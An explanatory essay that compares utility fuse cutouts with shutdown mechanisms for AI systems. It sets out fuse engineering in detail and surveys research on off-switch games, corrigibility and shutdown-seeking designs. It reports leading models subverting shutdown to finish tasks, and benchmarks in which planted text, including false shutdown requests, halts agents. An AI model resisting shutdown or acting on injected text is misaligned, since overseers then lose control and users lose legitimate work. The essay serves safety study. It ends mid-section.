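# Fuse Cutouts and Hot Sticks as a Model for Shutting Down AI Systems Without Their Cooperation

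## A shutdown that does not need the AI system's cooperation

A fuse cutout is a combined fuse and switch on an overhead power line. A typical one hangs on a pole just ahead of a transformer, the metal can that lowers the line's high voltage for a few houses. All the current that reaches the transformer passes through the cutout. The cutout holds an insulating tube with a contact at the top and a hinge at the bottom. The tube contains a fuse link, a replaceable piece of metal that carries the current and melts when too much flows for too long.

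The cutout can open in two ways. If the transformer develops a short circuit, the current surges and the link melts. The tube then drops out of its upper contact, swings down on its hinge under its own weight and hangs there. Engineers call this automatic operation a trip. The other way is by hand. A line worker standing on the ground reaches up with a hot stick, a long insulated pole, hooks the ring at the top of the tube and pulls. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, defines hot sticks as tools that insulate the worker from live parts and allow work from a safe distance. (If the line is carrying load at that moment the worker also needs a special tool to deal with the arc, as the manufacturer A. B. Chance warns in its instructions.)

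Neither way requires anything of the transformer. That is the attraction for anyone who has to specify a shutdown for an AI system, and six properties of the cutout account for it:

- It sits in the path of the supply. Opening it is enough, and nobody has to reach inside the transformer.
- Fixed physics trips it. The link melts at a certain temperature whether or not anyone is watching.
- It takes no signal from the control logic of the equipment. Electronics further down the line may report that all is well, and the link will still melt.
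- It stays open until a person restores it, by fitting a new link if the old one has melted and closing the tube again.
- The gap is visible. Anyone on the road below can see a hanging tube.
- A person can work it from a distance.

The fuse link trips by fixed physics, but it responds only to current, and utilities choose it for a narrow job. Under its utility standard, for example, the City of Columbus generally fuses transformers against short circuits rather than overloads, so a transformer that runs somewhat too hot may keep running. The link is dependable against short circuits because a short circuit always produces a large current, which is what trips the link.

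### What there is to switch off

The AI system to be shut down is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training is a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, over many examples. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs from inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the model, which is the program that turns inputs into outputs, from the system, which is one or more models together with parts such as a chat interface.

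The weights matter for shutdown partly because they are only data, and a copy of them is enough to run the model on other suitable computers. They are also unreadable in practice. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which proposes a design for containing dangerous models, notes that Llama 3.1, an openly available model, has 405 billion parameters, and that the internal organisation of such models is opaque to the people who make them. An engineer can tell from a fuse link's rating roughly when it will melt, but nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do when someone tells it to stop.

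Large models also run on many chips at once, usually GPUs (processors first made for graphics) in a data centre, a building full of networked servers. Mickens and colleagues describe a model service as a distributed system in which requests wait in queues, one or more replicas of the model answer them, and ordinary processors spread the work across the GPUs and manage the model's access to databases and other outside services. Unlike the transformer on the pole, which has one tube in front of it, a model service may have many supplies, and stopping one replica can leave the others answering.

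*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), a legal paper on whether rights for AI would rule out mandatory shutdown, distinguishes an off-switch, which suspends a system reversibly and stores its weights and state, from a kill switch, which deletes it permanently. A cutout is reversible, since the supply returns when someone closes the tube. A sudden power cut to a data centre is almost as reversible, but although weights on disk survive, whatever the chips held in working memory is lost unless something saved it first.

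### Asking the model, stopping its software, cutting its supply

Cooperation in a shutdown is anything the system must do, or refrain from doing, for the shutdown to succeed. Many designs that look independent rely on the system refraining from something. Suppose a short script ends the model's program at midnight, and the model has permission to edit the script. The shutdown works only if the model leaves the script alone, so it still needs the model's cooperation.

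A non-learned shutdown stops a system through fixed physics, wiring or simple logic, without using a trained model. This is different from a shutdown that doesn't need the system's cooperation. The midnight script contains no trained model, but it works only if the system doesn't interfere with it. Conversely, a relay that cuts power to a rack of servers may be well out of the model's reach but still depend on a trained classifier to trigger it. A specification therefore has to cover both what the mechanism consists of and what it needs from the system it stops.

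The simplest way to stop a model is to instruct it to shut down, which works if the model complies. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes an unusual variant, which is to give the AI the primary goal of being turned off. A common worry is that a capable system will prevent its own shutdown because being off would interfere with its goals, and the proposal tries to reverse that incentive. Because this safety valve consists of the system's own goals, it is close to the opposite of a fuse. Conitzer warns that the system might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it really had been turned off.

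An operator can also stop the software around the model by ending its program or revoking its permissions. This is a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges before discussing harder cases. The weakness is that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, works with the same kinds of files, commands and permissions that the shutdown uses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites observations that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of that year, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A software stop may still be the right first resort because it is quick and does little damage, but the operator needs another way to shut the system down if it fails.

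The remaining method is to cut something that the model cannot influence, such as its power feed or its network cable. In the *Guillotine* design, an electromechanical device disconnects the data centre's network cables if a model gets past the barriers in software and in the chips. Only this method resembles the cutout, and the resemblance depends more on whether the model can influence the switch than on whether the switch is physical. If a physical power switch accepts commands over a network and the model can log in to it, the model might influence the switch as it might influence other software.

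*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model so that its internal processing is diverted when it begins to produce something harmful. In tests on a small model, Mistral-7B, average compliance with harmful requests across a range of attacks fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent. That is a large improvement in the model's behaviour, but machine-learning "circuit breakers" leave the model running, so they are not cuts in the sense used here.

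### From Turing's remark to a research problem

Alan Turing raised the idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. He supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species would feel "greatly humbled".

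This is hardly a safety proposal. Turing mentions the power cut only as an example, in a subordinate clause, then compares the humiliation with that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. *Can Digital Computers Think?* doesn't explain who would turn off the power or how they would recognise a strategic moment. Shutdown was also simpler to imagine then, because Turing was thinking of a single large machine that could be unplugged, probably at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester computer of the day.

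Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) took up the remark in *The Off-Switch Game* and asked how hard it would be to carry out. They modelled the problem as a game between a human, who can press an off-switch, and a robot, which moves first and can disable the switch. They then worked out what the robot would have to believe to leave the switch alone. Their question about the robot's incentives is a good one, but the cutout suggests changing a different part of the game, by building the switch so that the robot has no move that disables it.

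*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, considered an "Off Switch" that would operate within a country or under an international agreement, and criticized plans for one as lacking a concrete goal. Its open questions included how to design the switch in detail, who should control it, and how far AI could spread before a switch became infeasible.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a meeting that April of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sets out priorities for technical research on AI safety. It includes off-switches among them, defining one as a mechanism for "the effective shutdown of a system". Two of the reasons it gives for why shutdown is hard apply even to a system that cooperates fully. The system may be running in many places at once, and it may be doing something critical, such as driving a car, that another system has to take over.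 The designer therefore needs a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. Disconnection is usually enough to reach a safe state for a transformer with a short circuit, but not for a car on a motorway.

*The Singapore Consensus* puts systems that act to prevent their own shutdown under a separate heading, next to corrigibility, the study of how to make a powerful agent accept correction or shutdown from an authorised user. This division is useful for anyone writing a specification, because much of the work on a reliable off-switch is ordinary engineering that engineers can do without knowing what goals a future system might have.

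The same document contains Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics which holds that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. This seems to count against a fuse, which is far simpler than a language model. The objection has force against a device that tries to steer a model through all its possible behaviours, but a fuse only has to turn the model off, which takes very little complexity. The law may well apply to deciding *when* to turn it off, because telling dangerous activity from harmless activity could take a good deal of judgement.

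### What might carry over

The cutout is a precedent only by analogy. Power engineers built it to interrupt excess current, and A. B. Chance states that its cutout protects equipment, not a person who touches a live part. Its long service on utility poles is not evidence that a similar device would stop an AI system, because an AI system might move to other hardware or persuade an operator to restore its power, which a transformer cannot do.

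The analogy is still useful because it turns a vague demand for an off-switch into specific properties that a designer can look for one at a time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the simple case for switching AI off assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These conditions usually hold on the pole because the fault produces a large current, all the current the transformer draws passes through one fuse tube, and a trip usually cuts power to only a few houses.

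Two of the cutout's properties, a visible gap and a switch that people can work from a distance, look like matters of construction, and a data centre could probably have both. A place in the path of the supply is harder to secure once the weights exist in more than one building. Whether the trip by fixed physics can carry over to AI is most doubtful, because it needs a measurable quantity that must rise whenever a learned system does something dangerous, as current must rise in a short circuit, and it is far from obvious that such a quantity exists.

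## Sizing, opening and replacing a fuse cutout

A fuse link melts when too much current flows through it, but a healthy transformer also briefly draws many times its normal current whenever someone switches it on. A link that melted then would cut off a few houses when nothing dangerous was happening, which engineers call a false trip. A very heavy link would avoid false trips but let the transformer burn during a real fault. Someone therefore has to choose the link, and the choice depends on what happens inside the tube.

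### From melting to an open circuit

The metal that melts in a typical fuse link is about 30 millimetres long, according to Leach (2019) in *A High-Voltage Fuse Tutorial and Application Guide*. Current heats this metal, and its resistance rises as it gets hotter, which makes it heat faster. When the metal gains heat faster than the link can lose it, the metal melts and breaks.

The current continues across the gap as an arc, a channel of hot ionised gas that conducts so well that the fault current barely changes. The arc breaks down the material around it, which gives off more gas. At low fault currents, a small auxiliary tube around the metal supplies enough gas. At high fault currents, that tube bursts and the lining of the main tube supplies the gas instead. The gas rushes out of the end of the tube, carrying ionised material with it, while a spring-loaded lever at the bottom pulls the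 loose end of the link away and stretches the arc.

The arc finally goes out when the current passes through zero, which an alternating current does twice in every cycle, or every 8.3 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. Voltage then builds up again across the gap. If the gas has cleared out enough of the conducting material, the arc can't restart and the interruption is complete. A cutout therefore limits how long a fault lasts but not how large the current gets. (Another family of fuses, packed with sand, can force a large fault current to zero before its first peak.)

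The link's cable tail holds a latch in place at the bottom of the tube, and the latch releases once the metal melts. As Leach describes it, the tube swings open after the current has stopped, so the visible gap keeps the circuit isolated afterwards but doesn't interrupt the fault.

### Current, time and the two curves

A piece of metal with resistance *R* carrying a current *I* produces heat at the rate *I*²*R*. If none of the heat escaped, a given link would always need the same energy to melt, so *I*²*t*, the current squared times the melting time, would be constant. Doubling the current would then melt the link in a quarter of the time.

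In practice this holds only for events of about a millisecond or less, according to powerquality.blog's *AC Power Distribution Systems & Standards* (2021). A smaller current takes longer to melt the link, so more heat leaks away and the *I*²*t* needed is larger. At a low enough current, heat leaves as fast as it arrives, so the link stays warm but never melts. The IEEE Switchgear Committee's *Presenting IEEE C37.48.1* (2003), a tutorial from a professional body that writes US fuse standards, calls this state thermal equilibrium.

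Manufacturers publish two curves for each type of fuse link, plotting time against current on logarithmic scales, with time usually running from 0.01 to 1,000 seconds. The minimum-melt curve shows the shortest time in which a link of that type should melt at each current. The total-clearing curve shows the longest time until the current stops, including arcing and the variation between links. Between the two curves, a particular link may or may not have opened.

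K links are a fast standard type of fuse link, and a 6K link is rated at 6 amperes. S&C Electric Company's *TCC Number 165–6* (2018), a US maker's curve sheet for K links, assumes that the link starts at 25°C and has carried no load. Any earlier load warms the link and shortens its melting time.

A fuse link melts at a current higher than its rating. S&C Electric Company puts the minimum melting current of its K links at no less than twice the rating, so a 6K link needs at least 12 amperes to melt. The City of Columbus, whose standard describes links with tin elements, allows a continuous current of only one and a half times the rating and warns that anything above this may weaken the link and make its later operation unpredictable.

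### A link for a 25 kVA transformer

Take a transformer with a capacity of 25 kilovolt-amperes on a 7,200-volt supply. Its full-load current is 25,000 divided by 7,200, or 3.47 amperes.

The link must first survive inrush, the surge at switch-on. It happens because the transformer's iron core normally saturates, as Mersen (2024), a fuse maker, explains. The surge is worst in the first half-cycle, about 0.01 seconds, and fades over roughly a second. An application sheet from Mersen (2018) gives the usual convention, which is that the fuse should withstand 12 times full-load current for 0.1 seconds and 25 times for 0.01 seconds. That sheet covers low-voltage transformers, but a set of training slides for utility crews, *Fuse Coordination Fundamentals for Line Workers*, has the same figures. For this transformer they come to:

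- 12 × 3.47 = 41.7 amperes for 0.1 seconds
- 25 × 3.47 = 86.8 amperes for 0.01 seconds

The slides add a check for cold-load pickup, the overload that follows a long outage when everyone's appliances start at once. The link should carry six times the normal load for 1 second, three times for 10 seconds and twice for 15 minutes. If the normal load is the full load, these currents are 20.8, 10.4 and 6.9 amperes.

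A designer would read a fuse link's melting times from the manufacturer's curve, but two published figures give a fair estimate. One is the minimum melting current, which is about twice the link's rating. The other is the speed ratio, which is the current that melts the link in 0.1 seconds divided by the current that melts it in 300 seconds. Wang's university lecture *Distribution System Protection* gives a speed ratio between 6 and 8.1 for K links.

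| Link | Current that melts it in 300 s | Current that melts it in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3K | about 6 A | 36–49 A |
| 6K | about 12 A | 72–97 A |
| 8K | about 16 A | 96–130 A |
| 25K | about 50 A | 300–405 A |

The 3K link looks too small, because an inrush of 41.7 amperes falls inside the range that could melt it. Hubbell's *Transformer & System Protection with Chance SloFast Fuse Links*, a manufacturer's guide that works through this same transformer, also rejects the 3K link. The link protects the transformer very well, but it leaves much of the transformer's overload capacity unusable and would blow on brief surges, so crews would have to replace it repeatedly.

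The 25K link, at the other end, follows an old rule of one ampere per kVA. According to Hubbell, the transformer would be destroyed long before this link cleared. The link would still disconnect the failed transformer from the line, which protects everyone else on the circuit.

That leaves the 6K and the 8K. City of Columbus puts a 6K link on a 25 kVA transformer that draws 3.5 amperes, and it passes each check:

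- **Inrush at 0.1 seconds.** The link needs at least 72 amperes to melt in that time, and the transformer draws 41.7.
- **Inrush at 0.01 seconds.** A current of 86.8 amperes for 0.01 seconds gives an *I*²*t* of 75. The link needs 72² × 0.1, or 518, to melt in 0.1 seconds. It needs somewhat less for a faster melt, because less heat escapes, but hardly seven times less.
- **Cold-load pickup.** A current of 20.8 amperes for 1 second gives 433. This is the closest of the checks, though the real margin is a little better than it looks, since a melt that takes a full second needs more than 518. The 10.4 and 6.9 amperes both lie below the minimum melting current.
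- **A short circuit on the transformer's output.** ABB's *Hi-Tech fuse application coordination tool* shows a transformer with a rated current of 15.6 amperes that draws 781.2 in this fault, about 50 times as much. The same ratio here would give about 174 amperes, which is well above 97, so the link should melt in under 0.1 seconds.

Hubbell chooses the 8K link instead, using a rule that multiplies full-load current by two and a half. It calls the result a fair compromise, but admits that people still debate whether the rule was derived scientifically or was just easy to remember. It then plots the 8K link against the transformer's safe-loading curve, which shows how long an oil-filled transformer can carry each overload without damage to its insulation. The two curves cross about halfway. On one side of the crossing, the link melts before the transformer is damaged. On the other, it only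 disconnects a transformer that has already burnt out.

A different ordinary link would move the point where the curves cross but probably not remove it, because the curves have different shapes. Hubbell sells its SloFast link as the solution. The link has two elements in series. A heater coil slowly warms a solder joint during a long overload, and a thin wire melts quickly in a short circuit. The combined curve follows the safe-loading curve closely. Hubbell is promoting its own product, but its argument is sensible because a single piece of metal has only one melting curve and the transformer needs protection against two different hazards.

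### Which fuse opens first

Current usually passes through several protective devices in series before it reaches a house, including a larger fuse where a branch line leaves the main line. If the transformer fails, its own fuse link should melt and the branch fuse should stay intact, so that only a few houses lose power. Engineers call this coordination. The City of Columbus calls the fuse nearer the fault the protecting fuse and the one nearer the supply the protected fuse.

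The protecting fuse should clear a fault well before the protected fuse begins to melt, because a link that partly melts and then solidifies no longer matches the manufacturer's curve. The usual rule is that the total-clearing time of the protecting fuse should not exceed 75 per cent of the minimum-melt time of the protected fuse. So if the transformer's fuse may take 0.06 seconds to clear a certain fault, the branch fuse should need at least 0.08 seconds to begin melting at that current. Leach says this margin generally also covers the shift in a fuse's curve caused by warm surroundings, at least for times between 0.01 and 1,000 seconds.

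The rule fails at high currents. A cutout can't clear until the current passes through zero, so the smaller fuse's total-clearing curve flattens at about the length of one loop of current. The larger fuse's melting time keeps falling as the current rises, so the two curves eventually meet. In the City of Columbus's table, a 10K link coordinates with a 15K link only up to 330 amperes, with a 25K up to 800 and with a 100K up to 4,500. Above these limits, both fuses may open, or the larger one may stay closed but have damage that can't be seen from the ground.

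Coordination also depends on which replacement fuse links crews install years later. S&C Electric Company warns that a scheme designed around its links may not work if crews substitute another maker's links of the same nominal speed. S&C has a commercial reason to say so, but it argues that its own links have a narrower tolerance, and a scheme that allows only for that tolerance would have no margin for links that vary more.

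Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, but a fuse link melts whether the fault is temporary or permanent. Wang contrasts this with a recloser, a switch that opens on a fault and then closes again a set number of times to test whether the fault has gone. Utilities can set the upstream recloser or breaker to act before the fuse, which saves the fuse but makes the lights blink along the whole feeder. They can also delay the upstream device and let the fuse blow, which leaves a few customers without power until a crew comes. *Fuse Coordination Fundamentals for Line Workers*, a set of slides that describes coordination as "⅓ science, ⅓ art, ⅓ luck", says many utilities mix the two approaches, for instance by saving fuses in storms and letting them blow in fair weather.

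### Opening the cutout by hand

A worker who opens a cutout with a hot stick can't count on the tube to put out the arc. The tube's lining produces the gas that does this when the link melts and an arc forms inside the tube. Pulling the ring separates the contact at the top of the tube while the link is still whole. If the line is carrying load, the current then arcs through open air, where there is no lining to produce gas. Leach says fuse cutouts can't break load by hand unless someone has fitted them with a means of doing it.

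The usual remedy is a load-break tool on the end of the stick. S&C Electric Company's *S&C Three-Shot Type XS Fuse Cutout* (2016), an instruction sheet for a cutout with three tubes, describes how to use one. The worker reaches across the front of the cutout, hooks the tool's anchor over the attachment hook on the far side of the tube, and swings the tool towards the tube until the tool's other hook passes through the pull-ring and a latch snaps shut. The tool now bridges the contact that is about to open. A firm pull, without jerks or pauses, opens the tube and extends the tool to its full length. The current shifts into the tool as the contact parts, and the tool interrupts it internally. The hooks may arc slightly, and the only sound should be the tool tripping.

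The City of Columbus allows its crews to use the tool to interrupt loads up to the continuous rating of the cutout or disconnect switch, and never more than 600 amperes. That limit covers ordinary loads but is far below a fault current, so the hot stick can't replace the fuse link in a short circuit.

S&C Electric Company's *Handling Tools* describes fibreglass poles for this work. To comply with an OSHA standard, the company tests them along their whole length at 100,000 volts per foot for five minutes. Hubbell's *The basics for applying and using cutouts* tells workers to keep out of the cone-shaped space below the tube and in line with it, because the tube expels hot gas and fast particles when the link melts, and the pole's insulation doesn't protect against these. After the tube is open, the crew must still test and ground the transformer before it is safe to touch, and must lock and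 tag the cutout where their rules require it.

### Replacing the link and closing the tube

Before fitting a new link, the crew should find out why the old one melted. Leach counts it as an advantage that a fuse can't simply be reset, because this encourages people to correct the fault. The old link can help with the diagnosis. *Fuse Coordination Fundamentals for Line Workers* explains that a fault above 1,000 amperes destroys the link's auxiliary tube almost completely, while a low fault or an overload leaves it unburst. A link can also break without a fault if someone pulled it too tight.

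The makers' instructions for an ordinary tube come to this:

1. Lift the tube out of its hinge with the stick and bring it down. Replace the tube if its lining has cracked or worn badly.
2. Unscrew the cap and slide the new link in from the top, cable first. Leave the small auxiliary tube on the link. It looks like packaging, but it clears low fault currents.
3. Turn the spring-loaded lever at the bottom as far as it goes and hold it there. Lead the cable through its channel and once clockwise around the threaded stud.
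4. Tighten the nut while keeping the cable taut. A pull of more than 10 pounds can damage a link, especially a small one.
5. Cut off the spare cable, to within half an inch of the nut.
6. Hang the tube back in its hinge with the stick.

To close the tube, the worker stands clear of the exhaust, puts the prong of the stick through the ring and swings the tube up to about 45 degrees from closed. The worker then looks away, because the fault may still be there and would melt the new link at once, and shuts the tube with one hard thrust. Finally, the worker eases the prong out of the ring without pulling the tube open again.

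### When a cutout fails

A tube can fail to swing open after its link melts. The cutout then looks closed from the road, though the arc may well have gone out. Hubbell lists excess cable as one cause and tells crews to check that the pivots move freely, particularly where dirt or salt builds up. The problem is worse in cutouts that break load by snapping the link inside the tube. If the link stretches more than an inch before it breaks, the tube may drop partway with the link still carrying current.

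Leaving a tube open can also ruin it. Rain gets into the bore and swells the lining, and the cutout may then fail to interrupt the next fault. Hubbell therefore advises crews to remove the tube if the circuit will stay open for long.

The fault current may be more than the cutout can interrupt. City of Columbus lists a cutout with a 100-ampere tube that can interrupt 7,500 amperes of steady, symmetrical fault current, or 10,000 amperes of asymmetrical current, whose first loop is larger. A current above these ratings melts the link faster, but the gas may not put out the arc. The available fault current depends on the substation and the length of line between it and the cutout, so a model that is adequate at the far end of a line can be inadequate near the substation.

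Wrong parts cause similar problems. Some caps have a rod that shortens the arc, and replacing one with a plain cap lowers the interrupting rating. Hubbell also warns against putting a small link in a 200-ampere tube. The link may fit, but the cutout then won't clear a range of fault currents within its rating. A test at only the highest rated current could miss this failure.

A fuse cutout releases hot gas and particles even when it interrupts the current successfully. Hubbell Power Systems' *Fuse Links* (2015) warns that these can cause serious injury, and the particles can start a fire if they land in dry grass. The gas can also cause a flashover, an arc across the outside of an insulator, so Hubbell tells utilities never to mount a cutout directly above a transformer.

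The link does not protect the transformer from moderate overloads. At twice its full load, the 25 kVA transformer draws 6.9 amperes, which the 6K link will carry for as long as the overload lasts, though the transformer may fail. A utility that wants protection from such overloads needs a dual-element link or a breaker that responds to temperature as well as current.

The most dangerous failure is probably a conductor that breaks and falls to the ground while still live. The transformer's own cutout can't help, because the fallen wire is on the supply side of it. The fuse that feeds the branch has to melt, and the current through it depends on how well the wire makes contact with the earth. Suppose the branch has a 40K link, which needs at least 80 amperes to melt, and the line is at 7,200 volts to ground. If the path through the earth has a resistance of more than 90 ohms (7,200 ÷ 80), the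 fault current alone will not melt the link, and the wire can lie there live for hours.

Neither S&C's curve sheet nor Hubbell's guides give a rate for this failure, and nobody could work one out from the curves, because it depends on the surface, the moisture and how the wire lands. A smaller link would catch more cases. A 6K link on the same branch would melt with anything under about 600 ohms in the path, but it would also melt under the ordinary load of a few transformers. Current is a poor sign of this danger because thirty amperes flowing into wet soil heat the link as much as thirty amperes flowing to kitchen appliances. This difficulty may be worse for any single measurement meant to trip an AI shutdown.

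## Whether the system's own consent can be relied on

Consent here means that the system cooperates with a shutdown although it could do otherwise. Unlike an electrical transformer, an AI system may pursue a goal that a shutdown could frustrate, which could give it a reason to withhold consent.

### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to sort a library's records. It can't sort them while it is off, so if it ranks its options by how many records each would leave sorted, it will usually rank staying on above letting itself be shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for almost any goal. The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, but it does require a system capable enough to foresee a shutdown and consider preventing it. Simple programs can't do this, so they stop when someone presses the button.

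Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people ask. Staying on helps with the records, but it may not help with its goals as a whole. This seems right, so the argument can't show that a given system will resist. The designer also needs to know how much importance training has led the system to give people's requests, and nobody can read that from the weights.

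Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction in at least four ways:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive the people in charge of it.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to shut it down as it changes itself or builds other systems.

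It is hard to write a goal that makes a system leave its shutdown button alone. Suppose a system scores 10 for finishing its normal work and 2 for shutting down when someone presses the button, and there is an even chance of a press. The system averages 6 if it leaves the button alone, but scores 9 if it uses 1 point's worth of effort to prevent a press. If the designer raises the score for shutting down to 20, the system averages 15 by leaving the button alone and scores 19 by using the same effort to get it pressed. If both outcomes score 10, the system gains nothing from either kind of interference.

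Soares and colleagues examined a scheme that keeps the two outcomes equal by compensating the system for whatever it loses in a shutdown. The scheme removes both of these incentives but creates other problems. The system would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that construction machinery it had programmed also obeyed the button. It could also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average, but building a device that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the compensation is based on the cases without a press, and those are now all heads. In 2015, no known design met all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button.

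Later researchers have tried training instead. Thorstad describes 2026 work in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between a long run and a short one. In small grid worlds, the agents learned this and still collected nearly as many coins as each run length allowed. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up a longer run even when it would be worth far more, so making the agent safer also makes it perform worse.

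### The off-switch game in numbers

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game tries to do what is valuable to a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who stops only bad actions, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to 6. The robot's incentive to defer is therefore 4, the difference between 6 and the 2 it would get from acting at once, its best alternative. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because it learns something from the person's decision that it didn't know.

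Now suppose the robot is certain the action is worth +10 and the person wrongly stops it 10 per cent of the time. Deferring is worth 9 and acting 10, so the robot has no incentive to defer. Two later analyses, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also find that when the person makes mistakes, the incentive to defer depends on the robot's uncertainty.

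The cases in between are easy to work out if the person errs equally often in both directions:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Person's errors | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10%, either way | 2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10%, either way | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10%, wrongly stopping | 10 | 9 |

If a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −10, a robot that thinks an action is probably good gains by deferring to a person whose accuracy is higher than its own confidence. At 60 per cent confidence, it would defer to someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent confidence, it would not defer to someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. People sometimes want a system that refuses to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where people would not want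 the toddler to be able to switch the car off. But by the same reasoning, a car that was wrongly confident would ignore a competent adult.

A designer might therefore make the robot less confident about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from the switch. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide.

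Soares and colleagues have a more basic worry that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. They imagine a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but unsure what produces it. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that the robot's goal is whatever the person actually values. The game's result depends heavily on that assumption, and nobody can set that goal by hand in a learned system.

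### A goal of shutting down

Conitzer proposes making shutdown an AI system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. A weak system does the work because it can't reach its off-switch, but a system that has become dangerously capable can reach the switch and turns itself off.

The design places one sandbox, a restricted software environment, inside another. The system works in the inner sandbox, and the shutdown button sits just outside it. Designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system out. For example, a public web page might release the system after a single visit, so that unrestricted web access would immediately give it a way to shut down. Similarly, solving puzzles about what other people are thinking might release a system that is able to manipulate people. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it.

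Conitzer compares this design to a pressure safety valve on a boiler. The pressure that creates the danger also forces the valve open, and the capability that makes the AI system dangerous also gives it access to the button. The comparison is good up to that point, but the AI system still has to choose to press the button, whereas steam pushes on the valve automatically.

The paper is frank about what could go wrong. The system might shut itself down in a destructive way, or spend a long time changing the world to make sure its plan succeeded. If its training also taught it to complete every objective, it might put off the shutdown until the work was done. People might come to depend on a system that one day worked out how to turn itself off. Conitzer's informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous system needs four strong assumptions:

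- Designers anticipate every dangerous capability and provide an exit that opens before the system reaches it.
- Capabilities grow in steps small enough that people test a system able to reach the button before they build a dangerous one.
- That system presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption may be the least likely to hold. After an unwanted shutdown, an operator would be tempted to restart the system with a shutdown that is harder to trigger, much as a crew might replace a blown fuse link with a heavier one without finding the fault.

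The proposal also conflicts with the requirement in *Corrigibility* that a system should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. A system that can't reach the button might do harm so that people press it. Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discuss this risk of manipulation in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), an earlier version of the idea, and argue that it is not so serious. It is easier to accept Conitzer's more modest claim that designers can add the shutdown goal to other safety methods and that it might work when those have failed.

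### Stopping an agent with text

Someone who has no access to an AI system's goals or servers may still control something it reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduced KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can stop an agent in the middle of a harmful task. It has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. It tests agents in four set-ups: an ordinary one, one that also processes images, one with instructions to ignore any stop text, and one built on a model with its safety training removed.

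The researchers put the stop text in the second page that the agent visits, so every agent that gets that far reads it. They then count how often the agent halts at once, leaving out the runs in which it had already refused the task. The averages across models and set-ups were:

| Kind of text | Agents that halted |
|---|---|
| Text found by an automated search for whatever works best | 47.1% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% |
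| A legal notice citing computer-misuse laws | 22.6% |
| A string of characters optimised against a different model | 3.7% |

The highest halt rate was 98.11 per cent, for the automatically found text on an image-processing agent built on Grok-4.3. The same method halted an average of 16.4 per cent of agents instructed to ignore stop text, compared with 56.8 per cent of ordinary agents. The legal notice halted 73.45 per cent of ordinary agents built on GPT-5.2 and only 0.16 per cent of those without safety training. These rates are upper limits in practice, because a real agent might never visit the page.

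The text comes from outside the system, but it halts the agent only if the model responds by stopping. Whoever writes the agent's instructions or trains its model can change that response, and if the agent is malicious, that person is the adversary. By contrast, cutting a network cable stops an agent's traffic regardless of its instructions.

Text that stops harmful agents also stops agents doing legitimate work. Agents built on GPT-5.2 completed 78.66 per cent of legitimate tasks without stop text, 22 per cent with the automatically found text and 0.8 per cent with the handwritten command. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found a similar problem when they hid false shutdown requests in data that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none, but Qwen was also the model most likely to ignore genuine requests.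 If an agent obeys every message to stop, anyone who can write to it can cause a false trip.

### How often models comply

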